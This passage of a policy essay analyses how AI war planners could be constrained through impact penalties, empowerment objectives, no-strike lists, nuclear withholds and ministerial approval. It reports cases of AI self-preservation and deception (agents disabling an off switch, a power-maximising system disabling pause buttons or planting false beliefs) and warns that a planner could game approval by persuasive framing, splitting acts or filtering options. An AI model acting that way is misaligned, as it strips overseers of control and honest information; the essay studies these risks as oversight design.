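Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm will not stay above the target, provided that the default act is harmless and the system finds out which acts did harm. In war, a staff may learn only much later that a strike prevented a settlement. By their formula, in a war of 400 decisions, learning of harm 200 decisions late raises the guaranteed limit on the harm rate by up to 50 percentage points. They also say that the method is better suited to controlling long-run rates than to preventing very rare catastrophes.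 A harm rate of 5 percent would offer little reassurance if one of the harmful acts killed the only person who could order B's army to stop.

### The leader or the air defences

This example shows how an impact penalty would work in a military plan. A's planner is comparing two strikes, one that kills B's leader and one that destroys B's air defences. The first scores 10 on the current objective and the second scores 7. The designers have listed three aims that the government might adopt later and estimated how much of each aim A could achieve.

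| Possible later aim | If A does nothing | After killing the leader | After hitting the air defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| B too weak to attack again | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Orderly withdrawal of B's troops | 6 | 1 | 6 |

Killing the leader changes the three values by 6, 1 and 5, an average of 4. Hitting the air defences changes them by 1, 1 and 0, an average of 0.67. With a weight of *λ*, as in the SafeLife version of the penalty, the two scores are

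10 − 4*λ* and 7 − 0.67*λ*.

The two strikes score equally at a penalty weight of 0.9. At lower weights the planner kills the leader, and between 0.9 and 10.5 it hits the air defences. Above 10.5 the penalty exceeds the military gain from either strike, so the planner does nothing, like the SafeLife agent that stopped moving.

The result also depends on which aims the designers list, because the penalty protects only what those aims represent. If the designers had listed only the aim of making B too weak to attack again, each strike would change the value for that aim by 1. Both strikes would then receive the same penalty, and the planner would never choose to strike the air defences over the leader, whatever the penalty's weight.

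Random goals may not solve this, despite their success on the gridworlds. A crate wedged in a corner gets in the way of most things an agent might do on a small board, but a negotiator matters to only a few goals. If killing B's leader makes five of 1,000 random goals impossible, a loss of 1 each, the average loss is 0.005. If bombing a bridge makes 100 of the goals harder, a loss of 0.2 each, the average loss is 0.02. The planner's penalty would be four times as large for the bridge, even though army engineers could replace it in days.

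### When doing nothing is not neutral

In most of the gridworlds the agent does no harm by standing still, but in war the enemy acts in the meantime. Suppose that B will attack next week unless A strikes first, and that either strike would prevent the attack. If A does nothing, its three later aims are now worth only 3, 1 and 2. Killing the leader still leaves them at 2, 5 and 1, but the average change from this new baseline is 2. Hitting the air defences leaves them at 9, 5 and 6, an average change of 4.67. The planner now penalises hitting the air defences more, even though that strike leaves A better placed on two aims and no worse on the third, and it will never rank that strike above killing the leader.

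Krakovna and colleagues noticed a version of this problem in 2018. If a car's AI driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes. When doing nothing is the default against which its actions are judged, the driver isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but concede that it is hard to define one for every task. In war, the equivalent might be to hold the present line and return fire. Someone still has to predict what B would do in response, and a staff that wants to carry out a strike can make its political harm look small by predicting a disaster if the strike doesn't happen.

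Using the first day of the war as the baseline would remove the need for that forecast but bring back the sushi problem. If B's president decided to resign, the planner would have a reason to prevent it, because the resignation would remove a counterpart who was there at the start.

The stepwise baseline handles delayed effects poorly. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that opens a door to leave a house. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A stepwise penalty that looks ahead applies when the agent opens the door, but the broken vase then becomes the default, so the agent gains nothing by going back to close the door. Similarly, a planner that disbands an army might be penalized for the predicted insurgency when it issues the order, then have no further reason to reduce the harm. The occupiers of Iraq did so by paying the soldiers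 they had dismissed. Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing with a default that runs from the start of the task, which would preserve the incentive to reduce harm, but the forecast behind that default becomes less reliable over a long war.

### Protecting the enemy's options too

In the original example, the strike on the air defences raised the second aim from 4 to 5, and the penalty counted this gain against the planner. But anything that makes A better able to keep B from attacking also makes B less able to attack. Penalising every change therefore protects some of the enemy's military options, which supporters of decisive victory want to remove.

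Penalizing only losses would fix that. The strike on the air defences would carry no penalty, and the planner would switch to it at a weight of about 0.8 instead of 0.9. The sensible ranking would also return when B is about to attack, although the weight would then have to exceed 4.5. But this change would remove the protection that led Turner and colleagues to penalize gains. When Krakovna and colleagues tested agents with an off switch, using inaction as the baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalized for any change left it alone. A military planner could similarly improve its prospects on nearly every future aim by taking control of more forces. Designers might therefore penalize only losses in the government's political aims, but penalize any change in the planner's own control. To do this, they would have to distinguish the two in the model.

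Relative reachability already penalizes only losses, but it averages over every possible state, including those in which B conquers A. If A destroys B's missile factories, some of those states become unreachable and the planner is penalized for it. Krakovna and colleagues propose giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback. For a war planner, those weights would amount to a list of the political outcomes worth protecting, and the method was meant to make such a list unnecessary.

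### Predicting politics

All these calculations require a model that predicts what each act would do. In the 2018 experiments, the agents had a perfect simulator for the effects of doing nothing, but no such simulator exists for a government whose leader has just died. The drop in a ceasefire's value from 8 to 2 is a political forecast, and the aftermaths of Savimbi's and Maskhadov's deaths would support very different forecasts.

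If A's planner predicts that B's vice-president will take over smoothly, it might score the three aims at 8, 5 and 6 after the leader's death. The average change is then only 0.33, less than for the strike on the air defences, and the planner would choose to kill the leader at any weight that permits a strike at all. If the forecast is wrong, raising the weight will not correct it. Comparing thousands of plans makes the problem worse, because many of the top-ranked plans will be ones whose political damage the model has underestimated.

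A staff could run the calculation with several models of B's succession and use the highest penalty. That would protect the leader whenever one credible model predicted chaos. It would also make the planner less likely to recommend striking anyone important, even when the opportunity was fleeting.

### Why counting options misleads

Designers might hope to avoid these judgements by counting how many outcomes remain possible. The economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu worked out what such counting assumes in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990). They set three conditions for ranking menus by the freedom they offer:

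- All menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus does not change which one offers more.

Counting the options is the only method that satisfies all three conditions. Each sounds reasonable, but together they give odd results. Someone who can travel only by train has no more choice than someone who can travel only in a blue car. If both can also use a red car, they count as equally free by this method, although the first can choose between a train and a car and the second only between car colours.

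A planner that counts options would make the same mistake with peace terms. It would score a plan that leaves three possible ceasefire lines a kilometre apart the same as one that leaves a ceasefire, a troop withdrawal and a prisoner exchange. Its results would also depend on how finely the designers divide the outcomes. If they split "B too weak to attack again" into ten degrees of weakness that all respond alike, the average change for killing the leader falls from 4 to 1.75, and the planner switches to the air defences only at a weight of 3.6.

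Counting reachable states also fails to detect when one option replaces another. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that destroys a vase but makes something else possible, so the number of reachable states stays the same. An attack that ends any chance of a ceasefire but makes a coup possible would likewise leave the total unchanged. Relative reachability does count the lost ceasefire, because the possible coup doesn't offset it, but it weights all lost states equally unless someone sets the weights. Kreps's approach values a menu of options by the tastes it might satisfy, so someone must specify those tastes.

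### Rewarding people's power to pursue goals

Designers could reward a planner for how much power people have to pursue varied goals, instead of penalizing it for damage. Researchers call this power "empowerment" and usually measure it by how much a person's actions determine what happens next. Someone who can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes has three bits of empowerment, because 2³ = 8.

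Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, base their measure on goals. If *C*<sub>*g*</sub> is the probability that a person could achieve goal *g* by trying, that person's power is

log<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>*g*</sub> *C*<sub>*g*</sub><sup>2</sup>.

Squaring the probabilities favours reliable choices. A minister who can certainly obtain either a ceasefire or a withdrawal has one bit of power. If the minister instead has four options, each with a 50% chance of success, the squared probabilities sum to 4 × 0.25 = 1, which gives zero bits of power. This makes the measure suitable when a counterpart's soldiers may not obey. But like counting options, it ignores which goals a person can achieve, so replacing an achievable ceasefire with an equally achievable surrender would leave it unchanged.

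In Heitzig and Potham's gridworld, a locked door kept a person from reaching a goal that the robot did not know. The robot tried only to increase the person's power, and in all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The test involved one person and no enemy.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive a similar measure from a set of conditions and work out how a system using it would behave. If a person gives the wrong order one time in ten, the system would ask for one confirmation before an irreversible act. But it would usually disable a button that let people destroy it, because destroying it would permanently end its help. It might also disable a pause button if it estimated that its help was valuable enough, and it might give people false beliefs about each other if those beliefs helped them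 achieve more. A military planner that resisted shutdown or deceived two governments about each other's intentions would be dangerous even if it correctly predicted that both would gain.

### Whose power counts

An objective that protects future options has to specify whose options it protects. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to increase one user's empowerment on boards that also held a bystander. An assistant could help the user by moving a box into the bystander's path. On 27 to 96 percent of the boards, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective, the bystander had less influence than under a reference assistant. The assistant could cause this harm without being hostile because its objective didn't include the bystander.

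Yang and colleagues also explain that reachability can miss this harm because an outcome may remain possible only if somebody else can bring it about. An election in Venezuela is still possible, for example, but its date depends more on Rodríguez and Washington than on voters.

Designers can make the choice explicit by giving each person or group a separate weight, which *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) calls a "caring coefficient." The acting agent adds the weighted prospects of the others to its own reward. One variant counts only whoever would end up worst off, and another gives no credit for improving on the initial situation.

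For a war planner, the present government's options are the easiest to justify giving weight to, since that government gives the orders. Its successors also need options, and how much those count depends on how steeply the planner discounts the future. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a planner weighing the annexation of Alsace-Lorraine in 1871 would have counted the lost chance of a separate peace with France in 1917 at about 1 percent of its value in 1917.

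Allies may want opposite things. In the earlier example, sparing B's negotiator was better than killing them by 15 for A, but worse by 10 for A's ally C. A planner that gives both governments equal weight recommends sparing the negotiator, but one that gives C more than one and a half times A's weight recommends the killing. Two allies sharing a planner would therefore have to agree on the weights before they agreed on the war's aims.

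The enemy population is the hardest case. If B's people have a weight of zero, the planner loses nothing by destroying them. The models that launched a nuclear strike in Touchent's game when they were already winning were in the same position. The 2026 objective counts everyone alike and gives extra protection to those with the least power. Suppose a citizen of A has three bits of power and a citizen of B has one. An operation that raises A's citizen to five bits and cuts B's to zero lowers the combined score from 0.68 to −0.04, even though A's citizen gains two bits and B's loses only one. With these parameters, no gain for A's citizen could make up for taking away the last choice B's citizen had.

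Such an objective, applied without exceptions, could stop A from defending itself, because B's soldiers are people too and defeating them reduces their power. Designers could count the civilian choices of everyone in B but not the army's ability to attack. They would still have to decide how to treat institutions that fall between the two. For example, B's interior ministry may be the only body that can enforce a ceasefire, but it may also imprison B's opposition. Heitzig and Potham leave people's power over one another for later work. Until somebody models that power, the weights the designers choose will determine whether a planner treats the ministry as a way to end the war or as a threat to the people it governs.

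## Protected targets and human approval for irreversible acts

An impact penalty works only if designers choose a suitable weight, baseline and set of aims. A government could instead list what must survive, such as B's foreign ministry and the telephone lines of B's army staff, and forbid the planner to attack it. For acts it does not want to rule out, such as killing B's president, it could require a minister's consent each time. Both rules are older than AI, and the closest precedent is in American plans for nuclear war.

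### Nuclear plans that could spare Moscow

A withhold is a target or class of targets that a war plan can leave out on order, so that it survives for political use. The Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the main American plan for nuclear war, included several. Burr (2005), in *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options*, reports that in 1971 even the plan's smallest attack would have used about 3,200 bombs and warheads. The targets included the main Soviet and Chinese centres of political and military control. But American leaders could leave out the centres in Moscow and Beijing to preserve lines of communication, or spare a whole country, such as Poland or Romania, that was not in the war.

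President Richard Nixon's government wanted plans for smaller attacks and clearer rules for holding back. The Office of the Historian's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169* reproduces a 1973 study that proposed sparing the enemy's national command and warning systems so that enemy leaders could see what kind of attack they faced, restrain their forces and negotiate. If the United States could not keep the war limited, the study called for destroying the same regime.

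Nixon approved the new policy, NSDM-242, in January 1974. In *Nuclear Policy*, Kissinger told him that the first limited options would come to him for approval within three months, followed by quarterly reviews. The president would therefore consider many of these choices in peacetime, before a crisis left him only minutes to decide.

In April 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger turned the policy into instructions for planners. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Policy Guidance for the Employment of Nuclear Weapons* (1974) distinguishes prohibited targets, which planners had to leave out of an attack, from optional withholds, which leaders could spare when they gave the order. The treatment of the government centres in Moscow and Beijing varied with the attack.

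| Purpose of the attack | How the centre of government could survive |
|---|---|
| Destroy the Soviet bloc's military forces | Leaders could order a withhold |
| Destroy those forces and the Soviet economic and political base | Leaders would have to spare the whole country |
| Destroy aircraft threatening NATO's European members | Planners had to leave it out |
| Disable China's national civilian and military controls | Leaders would have to spare targets in all large cities |

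Schlesinger's guidance allowed for sparing the enemy's leaders because their survival would help both sides control their forces and end the war. It also told planners to destroy the enemy's political leadership, to the extent necessary or practicable, so that it could neither fight effectively nor keep control at home. Planners could follow both instructions only in sequence, sparing the leaders in Moscow as negotiators and hostages while the war stayed limited and treating them as targets if it did not. They therefore had to keep the withheld attacks ready for later use. Schlesinger accepted that this kind of flexibility might make the forces somewhat less effective.

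President Jimmy Carter kept the arrangement in 1980. The Office of the Historian's *Presidential Directive/NSC–59* allowed American leaders to attack the Soviet political control system promptly or withhold the attack for a long time. But it also listed military command and communications among the main military targets, which could receive most of the initial attack. A Soviet leader might then have survived with the authority to accept a ceasefire but no way to tell the army. Ronald Reagan's 1981 directive, the White House's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy*, ranked Soviet leaders second only to nuclear forces as targets. Yet it called for delaying attacks on them so that they would keep enough control, and enough to lose, to want to end the war.

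When newspapers reported Carter's directive, Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists asked who would "be there to turn off the war" if American weapons destroyed the Soviet command centres. The option to withhold attacks on those centres addresses his concern only if somebody orders it and the leaders it spares can still govern after thousands of explosions elsewhere, and no war has tested whether they could.

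The history also shows how such a rule can fail. According to the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012), Secretary of State Edmund Muskie learned of the directive from the newspapers, because the White House considered targeting a matter for the Pentagon. The State Department, which would have had to negotiate with Moscow, therefore had no part in the final decision about whom to spare. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr 2020) reports that the military staff in Nebraska wrote the attack plans without reference to presidential guidance on matters such as sparing cities. Pentagon civilians gained some control over the process only in the mid-1980s. A government that gives an AI planner a list of protected targets would need people outside the planning staff to check that the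 plans follow it.

### What no-strike lists protect now

Armed forces keep similar lists for conventional war. A no-strike list covers sites that the law of war or a commander's own rules protect, such as hospitals, schools, embassies and places of worship. A restricted target list covers lawful targets that forces may attack only under stated conditions, for example with a small bomb or after a higher headquarters approves.

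The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) combined the American no-strike process and the method for estimating harm to civilians in one instruction. The Joint Chiefs' *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015) has separate steps for nominating and verifying an entry, approving the list, and changing an entry's status. Regional commands maintain the lists. A hospital can lose its protection if the enemy fights from it, though attackers must normally give a warning first. A commander can lift a restriction he imposed, but not one set by a higher authority. NATO (2016) tells its planners to take particular care with targets near anything on the no-strike list.

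A no-strike list can't protect a site if the attacking crew doesn't have it or if the entry is wrong. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew had taken off early without a copy. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because military databases still showed its old address.

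### Putting a negotiator on the list

A civilian foreign minister who takes no part in the fighting is generally not a lawful target, but a president who commands the armed forces may be. American presidents have banned assassination since 1976 without defining it. Usher describes a 1989 memorandum by Hays Parks, an army lawyer, which concluded that killing an enemy combatant in wartime was not assassination, however senior the combatant. The law may therefore allow an attack on someone the attacker will later need. A government that wants such a person alive has to order its forces not to kill them, and the restricted list suits that purpose better than the no-strike list.

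American commanders can already refer such cases upwards. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009) cites a process called Sensitive Target Approval and Review, through which commanders send certain targets to the secretary of defence or the president. A commander can treat a target as sensitive because of the political damage an attack might do, as well as the danger to civilians. But the commander has to foresee the political damage. An officer ordered to break B's army may see its pay office as an ordinary military target, although B would need that office to keep its soldiers obedient during a ceasefire.

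Diplomats should therefore help write the list, and it should protect whole chains of authority. For B, it might cover the head of government, a designated successor, the official who talks to foreign governments, the army staff who can order a halt, and the communication lines between them. Listing offices instead of names would extend the protection to whoever takes over. The attacking government would probably keep the list secret, because if it leaked, B's hardliners would learn which of their colleagues the enemy preferred.

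An AI planner can treat the list as a constraint, discarding every plan that attacks a protected target and ranking the rest. Of the two plans for silencing B's air defences, it would discard the one that destroys the defence ministry, which has an 81 percent chance of success, and choose the other, which has an 80 percent chance. The staff could then run the search again without the constraint and tell the minister that protecting the ministry lowers the chance of success by one percentage point. A penalty would not show this difference as clearly, because it combines the military gain and the political loss in one score.

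The planner might still obey the constraint but defeat its purpose, for example by sparing the ministry and destroying the power station and telephone exchange it depends on. Designers could instead require that the ministry remain able to contact every brigade within a day. Checking this requires predicting whether a telephone network will work, which is much easier than predicting whether B's next president will negotiate.

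### Permission given in advance

In March 2026 Israel loosened its approval requirements for killing senior Iranian officials. Defence Minister Israel Katz announced that he and Netanyahu had authorised the military to kill any such official once its intelligence and operational preparations were complete, "without the need for additional approval", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Israel says killed Iran’s intelligence minister* (2026). He added that "no one in Iran has immunity" (TPS-IL, 2026). Ynet reported that the permission also covered senior figures in Hezbollah and applied to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. A senior official told Ynet that such permission had never been given before, and that forces had to act within minutes of locating a target.

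Sources disagree on the date of the permission. Usher writes that Katz gave it within hours of the strike that killed Ali Khamenei on 28 February. But the Washington Examiner's *Israeli leadership give military blank check to target any Iranian official* (2026) reports that Katz said on 18 March that he and Netanyahu had authorised it overnight, and Ynet dated the change to "recent days". The March reports are better evidence because they were written at the time, and Usher's article also places the announcement in mid-March. The permission therefore probably came after the killing of Ali Larijani, which Israel announced on 17 March.

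Usher argues that the political difficulty of approving each killing acts as a restraint, and that without it such killings gradually become routine. The timing of two deaths counts against a strong version of this argument. If the March reports are right, Khamenei and probably Larijani were killed while political leaders still had to approve each strike on someone so senior. Approval restrains a government only when someone involved has a reason to refuse. It does give an ally or a foreign ministry a chance to object, and it leaves a named person responsible for the decision.

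A cabinet can approve killings in advance with care if it considers each enemy leader separately. But the Israeli order covered a whole class of people, so nobody had to consider whether a particular official might be more useful alive. Political leaders could still make exceptions, as they did days later when Washington asked them to spare Araghchi and Ghalibaf, but someone had to request an exception before the military found the official.

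The official who approves a strike may also be about to leave office. On 12 November Katz, by then a caretaker minister, wrote that the military needed no approval from the opposition "or any legal authority" to carry out strikes, according to Naharnet's *Israeli defense minister says no need for opposition approval to launch strikes*. The opposition leader, Gadi Eisenkot, had asked the outgoing government not to use force unless it faced a direct and immediate threat. A caretaker government that kills a negotiator takes away a choice that belongs mostly to its successor. Between an election and the handover, a country could require both the outgoing and incoming leaders to consent to such an act, unless it was needed to stop an imminent attack.

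### When a second decision is worth the delay

Suppose killing one of B's officials is worth 10 to A but costs 20 if A later turns out to need that person. Seeking approval takes an hour, during which one target in five escapes. If *q* is the chance that A will need the official, striking without approval is worth 10 − 20*q* on average. If the approver blocks every strike on someone A will need and allows the others, the average becomes

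(1 − *q*) × 0.8 × 10 = 8 − 8*q*.

Approval is then better whenever *q* is above one in six. If the approver catches only half of the mistakes, *q* has to be above one in four for approval to be better. An approver who consents to everything only adds delay, which helps A only if the average strike was a mistake.

A government should ask for approval where the chance of needing the target alive is high, as it is for a foreign minister or a chief of staff. For a missile crew, that chance is close to zero, and the delay would only let the crew escape.

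### What American policy requires

The main American rule on human control of weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

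Directive 3000.09 applies to weapon systems, so it does not cover software that only drafts plans or proposes targets. Suppose an AI planner recommends killing B's cabinet and an officer orders the strike with an ordinary guided missile. The officer has exercised judgement over the use of force, and the directive does not require anyone to ask how the planner chose the cabinet as a target.

American nuclear policy has gone further than the directive. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision to use nuclear weapons, so it covers advice as well as execution. A similar promise for attacks on an enemy's leaders and state institutions would close much of the gap in the directive.

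The Department of War's January 2026 strategy encouraged the use of AI agents for campaign planning and required officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts within 180 days. These terms make it harder for a supplier to forbid particular military uses, so any limit on what a planning agent may propose would have to come from the law or the government itself.

### How lists and approvals fail

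A list of protected counterparts will omit anyone the government hasn't thought of. A government can also lose a counterpart it meant to keep, as the United States did when Bremer's Order 2 dissolved the Iraqi army in May 2003. Regular reviews would help, and so would a rule against attacking enemy officials above a certain rank unless a minister has cleared them as targets. That rule would protect officials missing from the list, but some dangerous ones would escape while the minister decided.

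People reviewing a machine's proposals often accept them too readily, especially when short of time. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in Gaza had spent about 20 seconds checking each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a militant. The Israeli military replied that the system was only a database and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The number of proposals matters as much as the reviewer's care. A minister with two hours a day can spend 20 minutes on each of six proposals, but only 30 seconds on each if there are 240. Planning software can produce options much faster than a human staff, so ministerial approval will be a meaningful check only if very few acts require it.

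A government can test whether its approvers are paying attention by mixing a few bad proposals in with the real ones, with safeguards against carrying them out. If a minister approves a test proposal to strike an official who offered a ceasefire that morning, the government should allow more time for review or assign a different minister. It would also help to show approvers the best plan that leaves the target alone, so that refusing does not seem to mean giving up the operation.

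A series of repairable losses can also destroy something that no single strike would. Suppose A bombs ten military sites near B's defence ministry, each with a 5 percent chance of wrecking the ministry by accident. The chance that at least one strike wrecks it is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 percent, but an official approving the strikes one at a time would see only acceptable risks. President Johnson closely controlled targets in North Vietnam, and the war still grew step by step. The planner therefore has to calculate the combined risk of the whole campaign, including strikes already carried out, and ask for fresh approval when it passes a limit.

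B can also exploit the list. If it works out that A is sparing the foreign ministry, it may move its missile commanders into the basement. The nuclear planners kept the withheld attack ready so that they could end the protection once it stopped being useful. The American no-strike process likewise has a procedure for changing an entry's status. But if a field commander can end the protection by reporting that the enemy is misusing the ministry, the list will fail when the pressure to strike is greatest. Except in an emergency, whoever put the ministry on the list should decide whether to take it off. B's officials may still use their safety to organise B's defence, as Santa Anna did during Scott's truce, and A has to judge whether a possible settlement is worth that risk.

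### The case against delegating the planning

Some critics would bar machines entirely from deciding which enemy officials to spare so that those officials can make peace. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers should not do certain tasks, even if they can. He distinguished calculation, which a machine can perform, from judgement, which draws on human experience and values. Choosing which officials to spare is judgement in his sense, because it depends on what kind of peace a country wants.

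Human approval doesn't fully answer this objection, because the planner also controls what the approver sees. Suppose it compares 10,000 plans and shows the minister the best three, all of which kill B's leader. The minister can reject them, but won't see a fourth plan that traps B's army and leaves the leader able to surrender the army. If the strike later proves to be a mistake, the minister can't explain why nobody considered the alternative.

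Human planners have made the same kind of mistake without software, as the German naval staff did in 1917 and Bush's government did in Iraq. A complete ban would also stop software from planning fuel deliveries and aircraft routes, where it seems to help and forecloses few political choices.

A narrower ban is easier to defend. Only people could propose killing a national leader, abolishing a state institution or annexing land, and the software could only test their proposals. This would cause little delay, because such acts are rare and most take days to prepare. Of these acts, only killing a leader may depend on an opportunity that lasts minutes, and a cabinet can decide that case in advance. People could still choose badly under the ban, but they would have to raise the question themselves instead of finding an answer already at the top of the software's ranking.

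### Using a list and a penalty together

A list and an impact penalty fail in different circumstances. In the earlier comparison, killing B's leader scored 10 − 4*λ* and hitting the air defences scored 7 − 0.67*λ*, where *λ* was the penalty's weight. If designers set the weight too low, at 0.5, the planner chooses to kill the leader, which scores 8 against about 6.7 for the air defences. If it also predicts that B's vice-president will take over smoothly, it will choose that strike at any weight. With the leader on hold, the planner recommends hitting the air defences in both cases and reports that lifting the hold would raise the military score by 3. The minister can then ask whether the forecast about the vice-president is good enough to act on.

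The penalty is more useful for targets that aren't on the list. Nobody may have thought to protect B's army pay office, but a model that connects it to B's ability to enforce a ceasefire would lower the score of any plan that destroys it. The staff could use large penalties to find new candidates for the list. They could also use the model to find entries that should probably be removed because protecting them greatly reduces military success without preserving any plausible settlement.

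When the two conflict, the list should take precedence, since officials chose its entries and can answer for them. Designers must also give the planner no incentive to weaken that control. If they reward it for plans that ministers approve, it may learn to write persuasive proposals, or to split one irreversible act into several acts that need no approval. Its score should therefore not depend on whether it gets permission, and another team should examine its proposals.
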